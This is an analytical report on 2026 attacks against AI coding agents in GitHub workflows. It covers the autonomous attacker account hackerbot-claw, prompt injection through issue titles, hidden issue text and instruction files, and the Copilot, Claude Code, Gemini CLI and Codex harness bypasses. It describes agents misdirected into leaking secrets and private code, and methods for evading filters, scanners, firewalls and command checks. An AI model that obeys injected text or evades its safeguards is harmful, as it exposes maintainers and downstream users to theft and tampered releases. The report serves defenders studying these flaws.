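Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* describes the account as a fully autonomous system that needed no human operator for each attack. Much of the evidence for this comes from the account's own statements, including its description of how it scanned for known weaknesses and tested them. Hamsen and colleagues say only that it claimed to be an AI agent. Its repeated attempts fit that claim, but a person directing a model could have produced much the same pattern. At awesome-go, for example, the account tried six times in 18 hours, revising its approach as it went.

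Upwind also suspects a security tester rather than a criminal group. That would fit the harmless commit at Datadog, but deleting Trivy's releases goes far beyond what a tester needs to do to prove a flaw exists. Either way, the targets hadn't agreed to a test, so these were attacks in the wild.

### Attacks that needed no agent

While studying prompt injection on GitHub, researchers at the security company Radware found a campaign that did not use it. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) reports that they found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, 77 of them posted within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026. The attack was ordinary script injection, which has a long-established fix. The posts contained hidden commands that would steal a workflow's secrets, but only if the workflow inserted the text directly into a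 script.

The targets again included Trivy, along with the package manager Homebrew and GitHub's own documentation. The posts came from 74 accounts, many with genuine development histories, which suggests that the attacker had hijacked them. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases, but could not establish whether the attacker gained the power to change any code, used that power, or compromised software further down the supply chain.

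A much larger campaign began on 10 November. Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports that the security company Aikido named it wfx-loot and counted 4,837 stolen accounts that had opened pull requests across 61,764 repositories. These pull requests tested whether each account could change the repository. Where it could, the attacker added code that collected secrets, then removed the change and deleted the record of the run. This code ran in at least 1,806 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026).

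Most of the 61,764 repositories received a probe, and there is evidence of theft from about 3 percent of them. Some victims had done nothing wrong. More than 10,000 of the pull requests went to repositories that belonged to someone other than the account's owner, because one contributor's stolen token can give an attacker access to every project that the contributor is allowed to change. The attacker also altered some victims' cloud accounts in ways that would persist after the victims changed their passwords and keys.

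The attacker behind wfx-loot stole access tokens for AI tools, including those from OpenAI and Anthropic, but AI agents played no known part in spreading it. A stolen token can be worth money or give access to private work, even if its owner has never connected an agent to a workflow.

Attackers also used stolen credentials in other large campaigns in 2026. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Compromises About 1,900 GitHub Accounts, Targets Over 30,000 Repositories* (2026) describes an October campaign that tried to extract 3,174 secrets. Accounts affected by GhostAction were significantly more likely to be hit by wfx-loot the next month, although Aikido thinks different people were responsible. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) traces the Gheist and Testmetest attacks to stolen developer credentials. In May, the Megalodon campaign pushed malicious changes to 5,561 repositories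 within six hours, according to The Hacker News.

These campaigns involve far more repositories than the attacks on agents, but that is weak evidence of which method is more dangerous to a given project. Attackers can steal and use almost any developer's account, whereas an attack through an agent requires a project that uses an agent and has exposed it to strangers. An attacker who already holds thousands of working tokens also has no reason to spend time manipulating a model.

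### Whether agents create a new weakness

Some security specialists see these incidents as familiar pipeline mistakes with a language model added. In *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an Open Source Security Foundation advisory about hackerbot-claw, Robinson (2026) lists only conventional flaws and says that the foundation's existing security standard explicitly addresses them. Datadog Security Labs likewise attributes the Nx and hackerbot-claw incidents to unsafe workflows, and a separate series of malicious releases to stolen credentials. It found that 38 percent of organisations had at least one workflow that was open to script injection or had a dangerous trigger.

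Others see a break with the past. Upwind argues that hackerbot-claw was more than another misconfiguration incident, and Sharma describes an era in which AI agents attack other AI agents. Upwind and Sharma's employer both sell protection against such attacks, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. The main change they describe is an attacker that could search for flaws and exploit them continuously. That may change how often weak projects are attacked, but a person could have exploited the same flaws in Akri or Trivy.

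A stronger argument for novelty is that an agent can give outsiders a way into a project that never exposed a command to outside text. One way to test this is to ask whether each attacker could have got in by the same route if the project had used no agent.

| Attack | Way in | Role of AI agents | Same way in without an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Token with excessive permissions | Intended tool of the malware | Yes |
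| Nx, August 2025 | Script injection in a pull request title | Tool of the malware | Yes |
| Cline, February 2026 | Probably prompt injection in an issue title | Probable way in | No |
| hackerbot-claw, successful intrusions | Unsafe triggers and script injection | Attacker, by its own description | Yes |
| hackerbot-claw, attempts on Claude | Prompt injection in issues and an instruction file | Target, which refused | No |
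| Radware's campaign, September 2026 | Script injection in posts | None | Yes |
| wfx-loot, November 2026 | Stolen accounts | None, apart from stolen AI tokens | Yes |

The attacks on Nx and Cline are the most useful to compare because they were so similar. Each apparently began with a title that any GitHub user could write and led to an unauthorised npm release made with a stolen token. The standard fix for script injection would have completely blocked this route at Nx but done very little at Cline, where the agent would still have read the title and had the tools to act on it.

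The attempt on ambient-code supports the same conclusion. CLAUDE.md contained project documentation in ordinary English, which a conventional workflow would have had no reason to execute. It became a possible attack route only because the project gave it to an agent as guidance. People who say agents create a new weakness are right in this narrow respect.

The old rules still help, although they cannot make it safe for an agent to read text written by strangers. Robinson recommends giving workflows as few permissions as possible, keeping tests separate from releases and letting only trusted contributors start sensitive jobs. Cline and ambient-code both broke at least one of these rules. Datadog had restricted its sorting agent, which could have done little harm even if it had followed the attacker's instructions.

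These cases give maintainers a fairly clear reason to fix script injection, unsafe triggers and excessive permissions first. Those flaws account for most of the confirmed intrusions through workflows, and projects can fix them without giving up anything they need. The same fixes also limit what a misdirected agent could reach, but a project that runs an agent on text from outside the project still has to protect the agent separately.

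Very few confirmed attacks have entered through an agent. In these cases, outsiders tried to misdirect agents at three projects, Cline, ambient-code and Datadog. Only the attempt at Cline appears to have succeeded, and even there theft through the agent is only probable. No public account documents every step of such an attack, from the injected text to a tampered release.

The true number of attempts is probably higher. Sharma's detailed study of hackerbot-claw missed the two issues aimed at Datadog's agent, although they were in a public repository. They became widely known only because Datadog described them. When an agent refuses an injection, the only trace may be a log line that nobody reads. If the agent obeys, the attack may be even harder to identify because the intruder can delete the logs, as the wfx-loot attacker did, leaving the maintainers with no record of how their token was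 stolen.

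## Demonstrated flaws in how projects set up their agents

Researchers have shown several times how an attacker could break into a project through its agent. In the demonstrations below, the main weakness was in the project's own workflow, where maintainers had let strangers send text to an agent that could do much more than its job required.

### The PromptPwnd pattern

In December 2025, two months before the unauthorised Cline release, the security company Aikido named this mistake in Daelman's *PromptPwnd*. The pattern covers workflows that copy text from an issue, a pull request or a commit message (the note attached to a code change) into the prompt of an agent whose tools and tokens can alter the project. It also includes workflows that put the model's reply into a command without checking it.

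The four products Daelman discusses don't all have the same default protections. The GitHub components for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex normally run only when someone with write access triggers them, so a maintainer has to switch that protection off before a stranger can reach the agent. For Codex, Daelman says the maintainer would also have to weaken a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner. Google's component for Gemini CLI originally had no built-in check on who could trigger it, according to Wang and colleagues. GitHub's AI Inference is a simpler tool that sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer, but it has an option to connect the model to GitHub with a privileged token.

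Daelman calls it extremely dangerous to let people without write access trigger Claude. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could start a Claude workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even when the workflow kept the attacker's text out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools. This result casts some doubt on Wang and colleagues' advice to give the agent only an issue's number and let it retrieve the text through a restricted command. Restricting the command may well help, but the agent still reads the attacker's text.

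Aikido reproduced the attack in a private test environment without real tokens. Daelman calls this the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" that prompt injection can compromise a pipeline, but elsewhere calls it "one of the first verified instances", which is easier to defend. Daelman writes that attackers have begun to target agents in pipelines, but the only attack the article describes, the Shai-Hulud 2.0 campaign, started with a GitHub Actions flaw that Daelman doesn't connect to any agent.

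Aikido also said that the flaw affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. This claim rests on Aikido's word, because Daelman neither names the companies nor explains how Aikido counted them. Daelman also says that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths. Some could be exploited only by people who already had collaborator permissions, so the five may include companies whose agents outsiders could not reach. Aikido had a good reason to withhold names while companies were still fixing their workflows, but it also sells a scanner that looks for this flaw. The number is plausible because the mistake is easy to make, but it is not evidence that anyone attacked the companies.

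### Google's issue-sorting agent

Daelman describes one case in full, the repository where Google develops Gemini CLI and uses it to sort incoming issues. Google had followed the standard advice on script injection by passing each issue's title and body as separate values, but the workflow then included those values in the agent's prompt.

Google had also limited the agent to a short list of tools, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. But the agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Aikido's researchers made a private copy of the repository with test credentials and submitted an issue containing hidden instructions. The agent followed the instructions and wrote the Gemini key and the GitHub token into the text of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public.

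Permission to edit issues is useful to an agent that sorts them, but here it also provided a way to leak the secrets. Giving the agent fewer tools would have helped only if that had removed every tool that could publish text. Denying the agent access to the secrets would have been more reliable.

Aikido reported the flaw through Google's reward programme for open-source software, and Google fixed it within four days. The researchers never tried the attack on the live repository, but they used Google's actual workflow, which is strong evidence that the flaw was real.

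Wang and colleagues later found a different mistake in an example workflow that Google had published for other projects to copy. The model returned issue numbers and labels, and a script applied the labels to those issues. The script checked the labels but not whether the numbers matched the issues the model was supposed to sort. A stranger's issue could therefore have caused the script to relabel someone else's issue or pull request. Google corrected the example and updated its security guidance to cover who can trigger an agent.

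GitHub made a more serious mistake in its template for summarising new issues, which pasted the model's summary directly into a command. A stranger who could influence the summary could carry out ordinary script injection, even though the model had no tools. GitHub changed the template in late February 2026.

### OpenAI's Codex labeller

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to label issues in the Codex repository. One job asked the agent to choose labels, and a separate job applied them. This was more cautious than Google's arrangement because the agent did not need a token that could edit issues. In *Issue Labeler*, an undated copy of the workflow on another site, the agent's job has permission only to read the project's code.

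Any GitHub user could trigger the agent, and the workflow put the title and body of each issue into its prompt. OpenAI's guide, *Codex GitHub Action*, recommends limiting who can start such a workflow and cleaning up text from issues before Codex reads it.

Wang and colleagues simplified this workflow for their example in May 2026. They did not examine how far an attacker could get by influencing the agent's actions or the labels it chose. They also excluded sandbox escapes and cache poisoning, and assumed that any restrictions on the agent would hold.

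#### From an issue to the npm package

In November, two researchers at the security company Depi argued that those restrictions would fail. Worty and Madder (2026) write in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that their company's scanner had flagged the workflow. Customers who saw the warning thought it was a false alarm because they could not believe Codex would be vulnerable.

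The researchers' attack chain began with an issue that misdirected the agent into running commands. The commands then had to escape the agent's sandbox, which restricts its access to the network, files and other processes. After the escape, the researchers could read the memory of the program that manages the runner, where they found two tokens that were not in the agent's environment. With these tokens, an attacker could plant an altered file in the shared cache for a more privileged build workflow to run, much as the intruder at Cline probably did. The last stage was to take over the release pipeline and publish a malicious version of the official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month.

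The last stage would have exploited trusted publishing, which grith says would have protected Cline. Trusted publishing leaves no long-lived token to steal, but an attacker who controls a project's pipeline can use the pipeline's identity instead.

#### How far the researchers went

Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the package, and stress that it was the real package, not a test environment. Later in the same introduction, they refer more cautiously to "a potential path" to compromising it.

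The Russian news article *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment but did not demonstrate the release of a malicious version. The package at the end of the attack route was real, but the researchers tested the early stages on a copy of the route. Antipov found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the official package and says its users do not need to do anything.

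Depi's test environment also differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI's public workflow used a sandbox in which Codex could only read files, whereas Depi tested its escape with a setting that also let Codex write to its working folder. Antipov therefore considers the full chain unproven in OpenAI's original configuration. Everything after the escape depended on the tokens, so the attacker could not have reached the cache or the release by this route if the stricter sandbox had held.

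The cache stage is also doubtful because, on 26 June 2026, GitHub made the main branch's shared cache read-only for workflows that outsiders can trigger, according to *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This restriction appears to cover a labeller that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue. Antipov says only that the cache stage now depends on the particular workflow's permissions. The stage may have been possible when the researchers devised the chain but not by the time they published it.

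In the Codex case, therefore, only the early stages of the attack were demonstrated, and the later ones were inferred. The case gives good reason to think a flaw in the labeller could have threatened a release, but it does not show that a stranger could have published a version of Codex.

#### When OpenAI knew and what it changed

By the time Wang and colleagues' paper appeared in May 2026, OpenAI had acknowledged their report, but the paper did not list OpenAI's workflow as fixed. Most of the other maintainers who had replied had already made fixes.

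Depi reported its findings through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies, but Antipov does not say when. Worty and Madder wrote in November that they had started working together six months earlier and that this was their first operation together, so they probably reported the chain in May or later. If so, OpenAI left the agent open to strangers for some time after acknowledging the earlier warning. Aikido had also publicly described the dangerous Codex settings the previous December.

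OpenAI eventually fixed the configuration and replaced the agent with a request to a model that has no tools for running commands. It also allowed Depi to publish the findings. By mid-November it had paid Depi $1,000 but had not finished assessing the report, so the amount is weak evidence of how serious OpenAI considered the flaw.

Both reports begin with the same weakness in the labeller, an agent that anyone could trigger and whose prompt included text from a stranger's issue. Listing the reports as separate flaws would count that weakness twice. Depi contributed the sandbox escape and the route from there towards a release.

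OpenAI's change removes the agent that Depi misdirected, but it only partly addresses the problem that Wang and colleagues described. A stranger can still try to influence which labels the model chooses. That risk is tolerable if the script that applies the labels accepts only those on a fixed list and never treats the model's answer as a command. GitHub's template for summaries shows how much damage is possible without that precaution.

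### The same fault in nnU-Net and xtuner

Google and OpenAI misconfigured their own agents, but projects that only use such agents have made similar mistakes. One of these projects is nnU-Net, research software that learns to divide images into meaningful regions. Its maintainers used Claude to sort new issues.

Claude's GitHub component has a setting that lists which people without write access may start it. According to *CVE-2026-44246 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, nnU-Net's workflow filled in this setting with the name of whoever had opened the issue, so anyone who opened an issue could start the agent. The workflow also put the issue's title and body directly into the prompt of the agent, which could run commands.

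The agent had permission to comment on the issue and change its labels. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-44246*, the official record of the flaw, an attacker could have steered the agent beyond sorting issues and influenced its comments and label changes. The record does not describe a route to nnU-Net's releases. In an assessment included in the record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, judged that an attacker could automate the exploit but that its technical impact would be partial. CISA classed exploitation as "proof of concept", a category short of active attacks.

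OSV's *CVE-2026-44246* (2026) rates the severity of the nnU-Net flaw at 7.2 out of 10, or "high". Much of that score comes from how easy the attack would be, since a stranger would need no special access and no help from a maintainer. The expected damage to the secrecy and integrity of data was low. Cline's advisory rated its unauthorised release as low in severity, although that release reached real users, while nobody is known to have attacked nnU-Net. These ratings are therefore a poor way to rank the cases by the harm they caused.

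The flaw was in nnU-Net's automation on GitHub, and the maintainers fixed it in version 2.4.1. Installing the software, even an older version, did not run the agent.

InternLM's xtuner, a toolkit for training language models, had a similar fault, recorded as CVE-2026-42848. Wang and colleagues report that a comment could reach its Claude agent, so an attacker would not have needed to open a new issue. The maintainers have fixed the fault. The case is evidence that the mistake recurs, but Wang and colleagues give few details and do not specify which secrets the agent could reach, so it cannot support an estimate of the possible damage.

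### Why adding labels can put a release at risk

A program needs very little authority to label an issue, since it only has to read the issue, choose a label from a list and record the choice. These workflows were dangerous because they used a general-purpose agent for the task, which may also be able to run commands on a machine that holds valuable tokens.

The Cline case showed that limiting the workflow's permissions does not necessarily solve this. Until June 2026, GitHub gave even jobs with read-only access to the project's code a separate token for writing to the shared cache, regardless of which event started them. Such a job could use the cache to change what a release workflow ran.

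GitHub's new restriction blocks the usual form of this route with little disruption. An affected job can still read from the cache. If it tries to save to the cache, GitHub blocks the save, logs a warning and lets the job continue. Projects can still update the cache from a separate workflow that outsiders cannot trigger.

The restriction does not protect secrets that the agent can reach directly. Aikido's attack on Google's workflow did not involve the cache. How serious such a leak would be depends on what the stolen token can do. Daelman did not show that the tokens in Google's workflow could have altered a release of Gemini CLI, and a token that can only edit issues would not be enough. A token that can change code or publish packages would give the thief a much shorter route than the one Depi described.

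For labelling, maintainers can avoid most of this risk by using a model that cannot run commands, as OpenAI eventually did. They lose almost nothing, because choosing a label does not require running commands. The decision is harder for an agent that has to reproduce a reported crash or test a proposed fix, because that work requires running code. Maintainers who want that help could run the agent on a separate machine that holds no publishing credentials and shares no writable storage with the release workflow.

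## Demonstrated flaws in the agent products themselves

Google, OpenAI and nnU-Net could each have avoided their security problems by writing a more cautious workflow. But a project that follows the vendor's setup advice can still be open to attack if the agent's own safeguards don't work. Between April and August 2026, researchers published four sets of findings about such flaws, covering agents from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and GitHub.

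Each of these products combines a language model with a harness, the software that loads the model's context, gives it access to tools and enforces limits on what it can do. An attack can succeed because the model follows instructions it should have ignored, because the harness permits something it was meant to block, or for both reasons. A vendor can usually correct a fault in the harness, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed.

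### A check that let in any automated account

In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) showed how an outsider could bypass the default rule that only people with write access can start Anthropic's Claude component for GitHub. The component checked whether the account behind an event had write access, but exempted GitHub Apps, the automated accounts that outside services use to work on GitHub. Anyone can create an app, and it can open issues in any public repository, even if the administrators, who normally choose which apps to install, have not installed it.

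The component has two modes. One responds when a person mentions Claude in a comment, and in this mode the component also checked that the account belonged to a human. The other runs a prompt that the maintainers wrote in advance, and it lacked this check. Maintainers who used the second mode to sort issues and kept the default restriction had no reason to suspect that strangers could start their agent.

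The outsider still had to mislead the model, so RyotaK wrote an issue that looked like a technical fault, and Claude tried to recover by doing what the issue suggested. Claude Code runs certain file-reading commands without asking for approval, and these could read the running job's secrets. Claude could then copy the secrets into the issue, because its task required permission to edit issues. The secrets included credentials that an attacker could exchange for a token that could change the project's code.

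RyotaK illustrates this with Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow, which was already open to every GitHub user because of another setting. The exception for apps mattered more in workflows without that setting. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the repository where it develops the component, so an attacker could have altered the component. RyotaK shows a test commit made through the flaw, but any spread to other projects is an inference.

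Projects that copied Anthropic's examples, which use the version name "v1", would have run the altered code the next time their workflow started, but those that had pinned the component to a specific commit would have been safe until they updated it. RyotaK's scenario, which ends with the compromise of every repository that uses the component, therefore slightly overstates the attack's reach.

#### The example that other projects copied

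RyotaK also found that an example workflow Anthropic published for sorting issues mistakenly let any GitHub user start the agent. In its documentation, Anthropic called this setting risky and advised maintainers to use it only with very limited permissions, such as permission to edit issues.

That permission was more useful to an attacker than the advice implied. The component posted a publicly readable summary of each run, and Claude, if misdirected, could include the workflow's token in it. An attacker with the token could wait for a maintainer to open an issue asking for Claude's help, then edit the issue before Claude read it. Claude would treat the attacker's text as the maintainer's, in a workflow that could obtain write access to the code.

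The maintainers of such a project chose the dangerous setting, but they copied it from the vendor, so it is hard to blame them alone. Anthropic closed the exception for apps in January 2026, within four days of the report, and later made the component ignore issues edited after the workflow starts. RyotaK reports no attacks that used the exception. Attackers did exploit variants of the configuration mistake, and RyotaK cites Cline as an example.

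#### Later faults in the same component

Tenable (2026), a security company, reported another way for outsiders to influence the component. When Claude worked on a pull request, the component loaded settings from the submitter's copy of the project. Those settings could specify an additional program to supply the agent with tools, and the harness started that program without prompting for approval. Someone with sufficient privileges had to call on Claude first, but the attacker's program would then run with access to all the workflow's secrets, whatever the model did.

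Anthropic also added a rule that Claude should see only comments written before the agent started. In August, Sood found in *Claude Code Action Bug* that a later version applied this rule to one event but checked the user's permission on another. This mismatch let people with GitHub's "triage" role, who can manage issues but not change code, feed text to an agent with more authority than they had.

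### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three products under the name Comment and Control, a pun on "command and control", the channel through which an intruder directs computers they have taken over. Guan began with Anthropic's product, then extended the work to Google's and GitHub's with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In all three attacks, the attacker sent instructions and received stolen secrets through GitHub, so they did not need a server.

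Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one prompt injection pattern across three major agents, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Aikido had already tested much the same pattern on agents from Anthropic and Google the previous December. Guan's attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, which had several safeguards outside the model, is more original than the rest of the work.

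#### Anthropic's reviewer and Google's assistant

Claude Code Security Review checks proposed changes for security problems. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's account, explains that the component put a pull request's title straight into the prompt. It also placed no limits on Claude's tools and let Claude's process inherit all the job's secrets, including keys. An attacker could therefore write a title that told Claude to run commands, collect the keys and report them as a security finding in a public comment. The keys also appeared in the workflow's log, where maintainers would be less likely to notice them.

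The component had hardly any safeguard apart from the model's own judgement. Anthropic replied that it had not designed the component to withstand prompt injection. Taken literally, this means projects should use it only on changes from people they already trust, and those changes probably need a security review least.

By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that start when someone submits a change from an outside copy of a repository. A stranger could steal a project's keys this way only if the project had overridden that default. Some projects do override it, but the attack threatened fewer projects than the product's popularity suggests.

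In the attack on Google's Gemini CLI component, the outsider got past the component's written guardrails with an issue title followed by increasingly insistent comments, and the agent posted its full Gemini key in a public comment. Google responded by adding more warnings to the agent's standing instructions. Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent kept the same tools, so an attacker who got past the new warnings could do as much damage as before.

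#### Three safeguards around Copilot

GitHub's Copilot agent drafts a pull request for an issue that somebody assigns to it. An outsider cannot start the agent directly. In Guan's attack, an outsider put instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so the maintainer who assigned the issue saw only an ordinary request. Requiring a person's approval gives little protection here because maintainers cannot evaluate text they cannot see.

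GitHub expected three safeguards to contain a misdirected Copilot. The harness removed sensitive values from the environment of any command that Copilot ran, but other processes on the same runner still held them, and the command could inspect those processes. GitHub also scanned the agent's changes for secrets before publishing them, but the scanner missed tokens that were not in their usual encoding. A firewall blocked connections to unapproved addresses, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent submits its work.

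The agent put the encoded secrets into its pull request, and the attacker could then download and decode them. According to ThreatCluster, Guan extracted four credentials from one process. GitHub described the exposure as a known limitation of its design.

Neither account of these demonstrations reports an attack on a real project. The demonstrations show that Copilot's safeguards covered the obvious route for leaking a secret but not an indirect route available through ordinary development work.

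### A series of patches and bypasses

In August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent against its vendor's own repository in the default configuration, so that no vendor could blame a customer's mistake.

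That is strong evidence about the vendors, but a vendor's own workflow can differ from its product's defaults. RyotaK found that Anthropic's own repository used a setting that Anthropic's documentation called risky. A customer who installed the product without copying that workflow might have been less exposed.

In all three products, Meged found a fault that Witts calls a failed "trust handoff". The product marks something as safe for one purpose, and a later part of the system relies on that mark for a purpose that requires much more trust. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, likewise places the weakness in the harness more than in the model.

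#### Claude Code

The attack on Claude began with an issue. Claude Code applied 23 checks to each command the model proposed, meant to catch dangerous ones. The checks treated one option of the version-control program Git as harmless text, but Git treated it as the location of a program to run. This let the attacker run any code on the runner.

Anthropic responded by removing the agent's command-line access. Meged then extracted secrets through file-reading commands, which the harness approved automatically. After another patch, Meged got the secrets out through the public download counters on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

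Attackers could use Hugging Face's download counters to extract secrets through Claude Code because Anthropic had approved the whole site in advance for the agent's web requests. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-54316, these requests needed no permission from the user and also bypassed the project's own list of permitted tools. Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, and the site counts their downloads. An attacker who controlled which files Claude fetched could encode a secret as a pattern of downloads and read it back from the counters.

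CVE-2026-54316 covers only this last flaw. GitLab's copy of Anthropic's advisory credits Novee, which connects the record to Meged's research. The flaw's severity score is a moderate 6.0 out of 10, which makes sense for the flaw alone because it leaks data but does not let anyone alter code, and an attacker can exploit it only after finding a way to get text into Claude's input. CISA listed no known exploitation when it assessed the flaw in June 2026.

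Microsoft (2026) found a similar problem in June. Claude Code's file-reading tool could open sensitive files on the runner, so an attacker who had misdirected the agent might use it to collect a workflow's secrets. A project that stopped the agent from running commands could therefore still expose its secrets.

#### Gemini CLI

Google describes two serious faults in Gemini CLI in one advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). A person running Gemini CLI on their own computer has to mark a folder as trusted before the program loads settings from it. Nobody is there to do this in an automated workflow, so the program trusted every folder. If the workflow was reviewing a stranger's pull request, the program would load settings from a folder whose contents the stranger had supplied.

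MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record of CVE-2026-12537, describes a serious flaw. A malicious settings file could run code on the runner before Gemini CLI started the sandbox meant to contain the agent, and a refusal by the model could not have prevented it.

Exploiting the other fault did require misdirecting the model. Google advised projects that use the agent to sort strangers' issues to give it a strict list of permitted commands. But Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list in a mode that automatically approves the agent's actions. A project that followed Google's advice and permitted only a command for printing text had in effect permitted every command.

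Witts writes that Meged also exploited a weakness in Gemini CLI, which removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran but let those commands recover the secrets from their parent process. Guan had bypassed Copilot's filter in much the same way.

Google gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10. CISA had seen no exploitation by late June but judged that an attacker could automate the attack and take complete control of the affected system. Google changed the default so that workflows no longer trust a folder unless maintainers mark it as trusted, even though this would break some existing workflows. But in its advisory, Google tells maintainers whose workflows handle strangers' text to harden them and then mark the folder as trusted. The new default makes maintainers consider the risk, but a stranger's files can still be unsafe after the folder is marked as trusted.

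#### Codex

OpenAI's workflow ran Codex twice in the same working folder. The first run had fewer privileges than the second but could write to AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file. An outsider who misdirected the first run could make it add instructions there that the second run would follow. OpenAI fixed this by moving the runs into isolated jobs.

This is the least clear case of a product flaw, because Codex loads AGENTS.md by design and the danger came from how OpenAI's workflow connected the two runs. OpenAI's fix covers only its own workflow. Underhill notes that customers who built a similar one may still be vulnerable, although OpenAI's documentation now warns that AGENTS.md can contain untrusted text.

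Underhill says the researchers demonstrated the compromise of software used by other people, but elsewhere in the article claims only that the Gemini CLI attack "could ultimately lead to" such a compromise. The theft of credentials from the vendors' workflows is well supported, but there is no evidence that Meged released altered software or that anyone else used these flaws against a real project.

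### GitLost and the access a customer had granted

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows with prompt injection in mind. In slides presented in April, GitHub (2026) listed read-only permissions and a firewall among its protections. In July, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma described a leak that an attacker could cause without breaking through most of these protections.

In *GitLost*, Levi set up a workflow that ran an AI agent whenever an issue was assigned. Another automated process assigned the issues. The agent read the issue's title and body and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. Levi opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. The agent fetched the introductory file from a private test repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

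GitHub had guardrails intended to prevent this. Levi tried different wordings and found that a small change in phrasing made the model answer the request instead of refusing it. The failure was in the model's judgement, since the customer had allowed the agent to read the private repository and the workflow had allowed it to comment. A single comment was also within the limits of GitHub's separate output check. The agent did not have to steal a secret or contact an outside server.

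#### What GitHub allowed by default

Levi writes that an attacker needed only to open an issue in a public repository belonging to an organisation that used the product this way, and then wait. By default, an agent's tools can read the current repository and public ones, according to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*. Reading other repositories requires a personal access token that covers them, according to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so an organisation that had never supplied such a token was not exposed to this leak.

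News outlets disagreed about what was at fault. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* said that GitHub's agent "can be talked into handing over your private code", which makes every customer seem at risk. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) more accurately blamed the configuration.

But "misconfigured" may blame the customer too much. A company might reasonably let its agent read a private repository to check whether its engineers already know about a bug reported by a member of the public. The danger comes when the same agent also reads issues written by strangers and posts public replies, because it then has all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. The customer granted each permission, but GitHub's product allowed the combination and relied on the model to decide what it could reveal.

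The Next Web also reports Noma's view that GitHub cannot fix the flaw by changing code. That may be true of the model's tendency to follow a stranger's request, but it is less convincing about the leak, because a harness could block comments from any run that had read a private repository. Some useful replies would then need a person's approval, which seems reasonable for an agent with access to confidential code. A customer can also reduce the risk by issuing a token that covers only the repositories the task requires.

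No known attack has used GitLost. The only data Levi is known to have extracted came from test repositories, so the case is evidence that the combination of permissions is unsafe, but not of how many organisations have it.

### Which part failed

An attack counts as a model failure if ignoring the outsider's instructions would have prevented it, and as a harness failure if the harness had a safeguard that should have stopped it but did not.

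| Product and finding | What the outsider wrote | Safeguard expected to hold | Did the model fail? | Did the harness fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code component, RyotaK | Issue opened through an app | Check for write access | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code Security Review, Guan | Pull request title | The model's judgement | Yes | It had few limits to fail |
| Gemini CLI component, Guan | Issue title and comments | Written guardrails | Yes | It left the key within reach |
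| Copilot agent, Guan | Hidden text in an issue | Filter, scanner and firewall | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, Meged | Issue | Command checks and approval rules | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini CLI, automatic folder trust | Settings file in a pull request | Sandbox | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI, ignored command list | Issue | List of permitted commands | Yes | Yes |
| Codex, Meged | Issue | Separation between two runs | Yes | Partly, through the workflow's design |
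| Agentic Workflows, Levi | Issue | The model's guardrails | Yes | No |

A model that always ignored outsiders' instructions would have prevented every attack in the table except the one that used automatic folder trust. No vendor has such a model, and these researchers could retry until an attack worked.

A harness that worked as intended would have stopped more than half of the attacks even after the model had failed, so maintainers have good reason to prefer limits that the harness enforces. This also makes the faults in Gemini CLI troubling, since maintainers had no easy way to discover that the program was not enforcing their limits.

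GitLost is an exception because there was no broken limit to repair. Preventing it required a rule, set in advance, that an agent with access to private code should not answer strangers in public. The customer had not set that rule for this workflow, and GitHub's default settings did not include it.

### Why blocking commands kept failing

After Guan's report, Anthropic blocked the command that Claude had used to inspect other processes. Guan pointed out that a different command could obtain the same information but, according to SecurityWeek, did not attempt a complete bypass after the change. The objection is still sound, because a general-purpose computer usually has several ways to read the same data, and a list of forbidden commands blocks only the ones it names.

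The attack through Git exposed a different weakness in checking each command more carefully. The harness has to predict what a program will do with every option it receives. If the harness and the program interpret an option differently, a command can pass inspection and still do something dangerous.

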